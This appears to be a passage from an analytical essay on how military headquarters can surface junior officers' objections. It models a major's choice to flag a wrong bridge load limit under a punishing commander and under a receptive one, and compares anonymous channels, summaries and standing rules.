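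The juniors with the hidden channel provide a little evidence for the idea, since they still felt ignored even though the group received their arguments. A headquarters could partly fix this by replying to each concern. If the system numbers every concern and shows the commander's answer beside it, the major can see that somebody checked the bridge without anyone learning who asked.

Summaries can also make a warning seem less urgent. Tamme and Levin cite a study by Romney and colleagues of 555 occasions when employees spoke up. Reports of problems tended to get a more urgent response, and organizations acted on 83 per cent of the urgent cases, compared with 71 per cent on average. A summary that turns "a loaded tanker will go through this bridge tonight" into "some concern about infrastructure" protects the major but leaves out the reason to hurry. Summaries should keep the figure, the place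 and the deadline word for word.

In a staff of eight, those details are enough to identify the author, so the method suits an army better than a brigade. If forty headquarters send in their concerns and a dozen report that the tool gets bridge limits wrong, whoever maintains the tool can correct it without knowing which officers reported the problem. The summary of those concerns may take a month, so it will help with later river crossings but not the one being planned.

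### The major under two commanders

In the opening scene, the commander is already discussing timings while the major looks at the dissent box. Suppose first that this commander punishes objections. The major puts p at 0.04 and q at 0.50, so speaking up is worth 3 against an expected penalty of 20, and better wording won't close that gap.

The signed, compulsory objection doesn't close the gap either. With S at 4, writing about the bridge brings the major a benefit of 6 against an expected penalty of 20, so the major writes about late paperwork. The list of assumptions comes closer. If the commander has to guess among four officers, q falls to 0.125, but the expected penalty of 5 is still more than the benefit of 3, so the major marks the weather forecast instead. The tool generates a question about whether the plan relies too heavily on one crossing, but the commander says it always generates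 that question, and nobody adds anything.

The note from 13:30 works better. Every section had to list its figures and no plan existed yet, so the major put q at 0.05 and the expected penalty at 2, which is less than 3. At 14:03 the clerk reports two load limits for the same bridge. The commander now has the information but can still carry on, saying that engineers are always too cautious.

To prevent that, division headquarters would need a standing rule that no order goes out while two figures for a critical crossing differ. The engineer would have to confirm one of them, and a commander who wanted to overrule the engineer would have to sign for that decision. Under this rule, the engineer confirms the lower limit at 14:20, and the commander irritably sends the tankers to the ford. The commander knows whose note started this, so someone outside the brigade still needs to review the major's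 next evaluation.

Now suppose the commander listens to objections. The major puts p at 0.30 and q at 0.05, so speaking up is worth 16 against 2. When the northern bridge appears at the top of the ranking, the major says the load limit is wrong. The ballot would only slow things down here, because the commander couldn't ask whoever marked the bridge how old the engineer report was.

The early note is still worth ten minutes, but on another day the major might have been awake for 30 hours, read the tool's confidently worded paragraph about the bridge and concluded that the engineer report must be out of date. Even then, the clerk would find two load limits, and this commander would ask which was newer.
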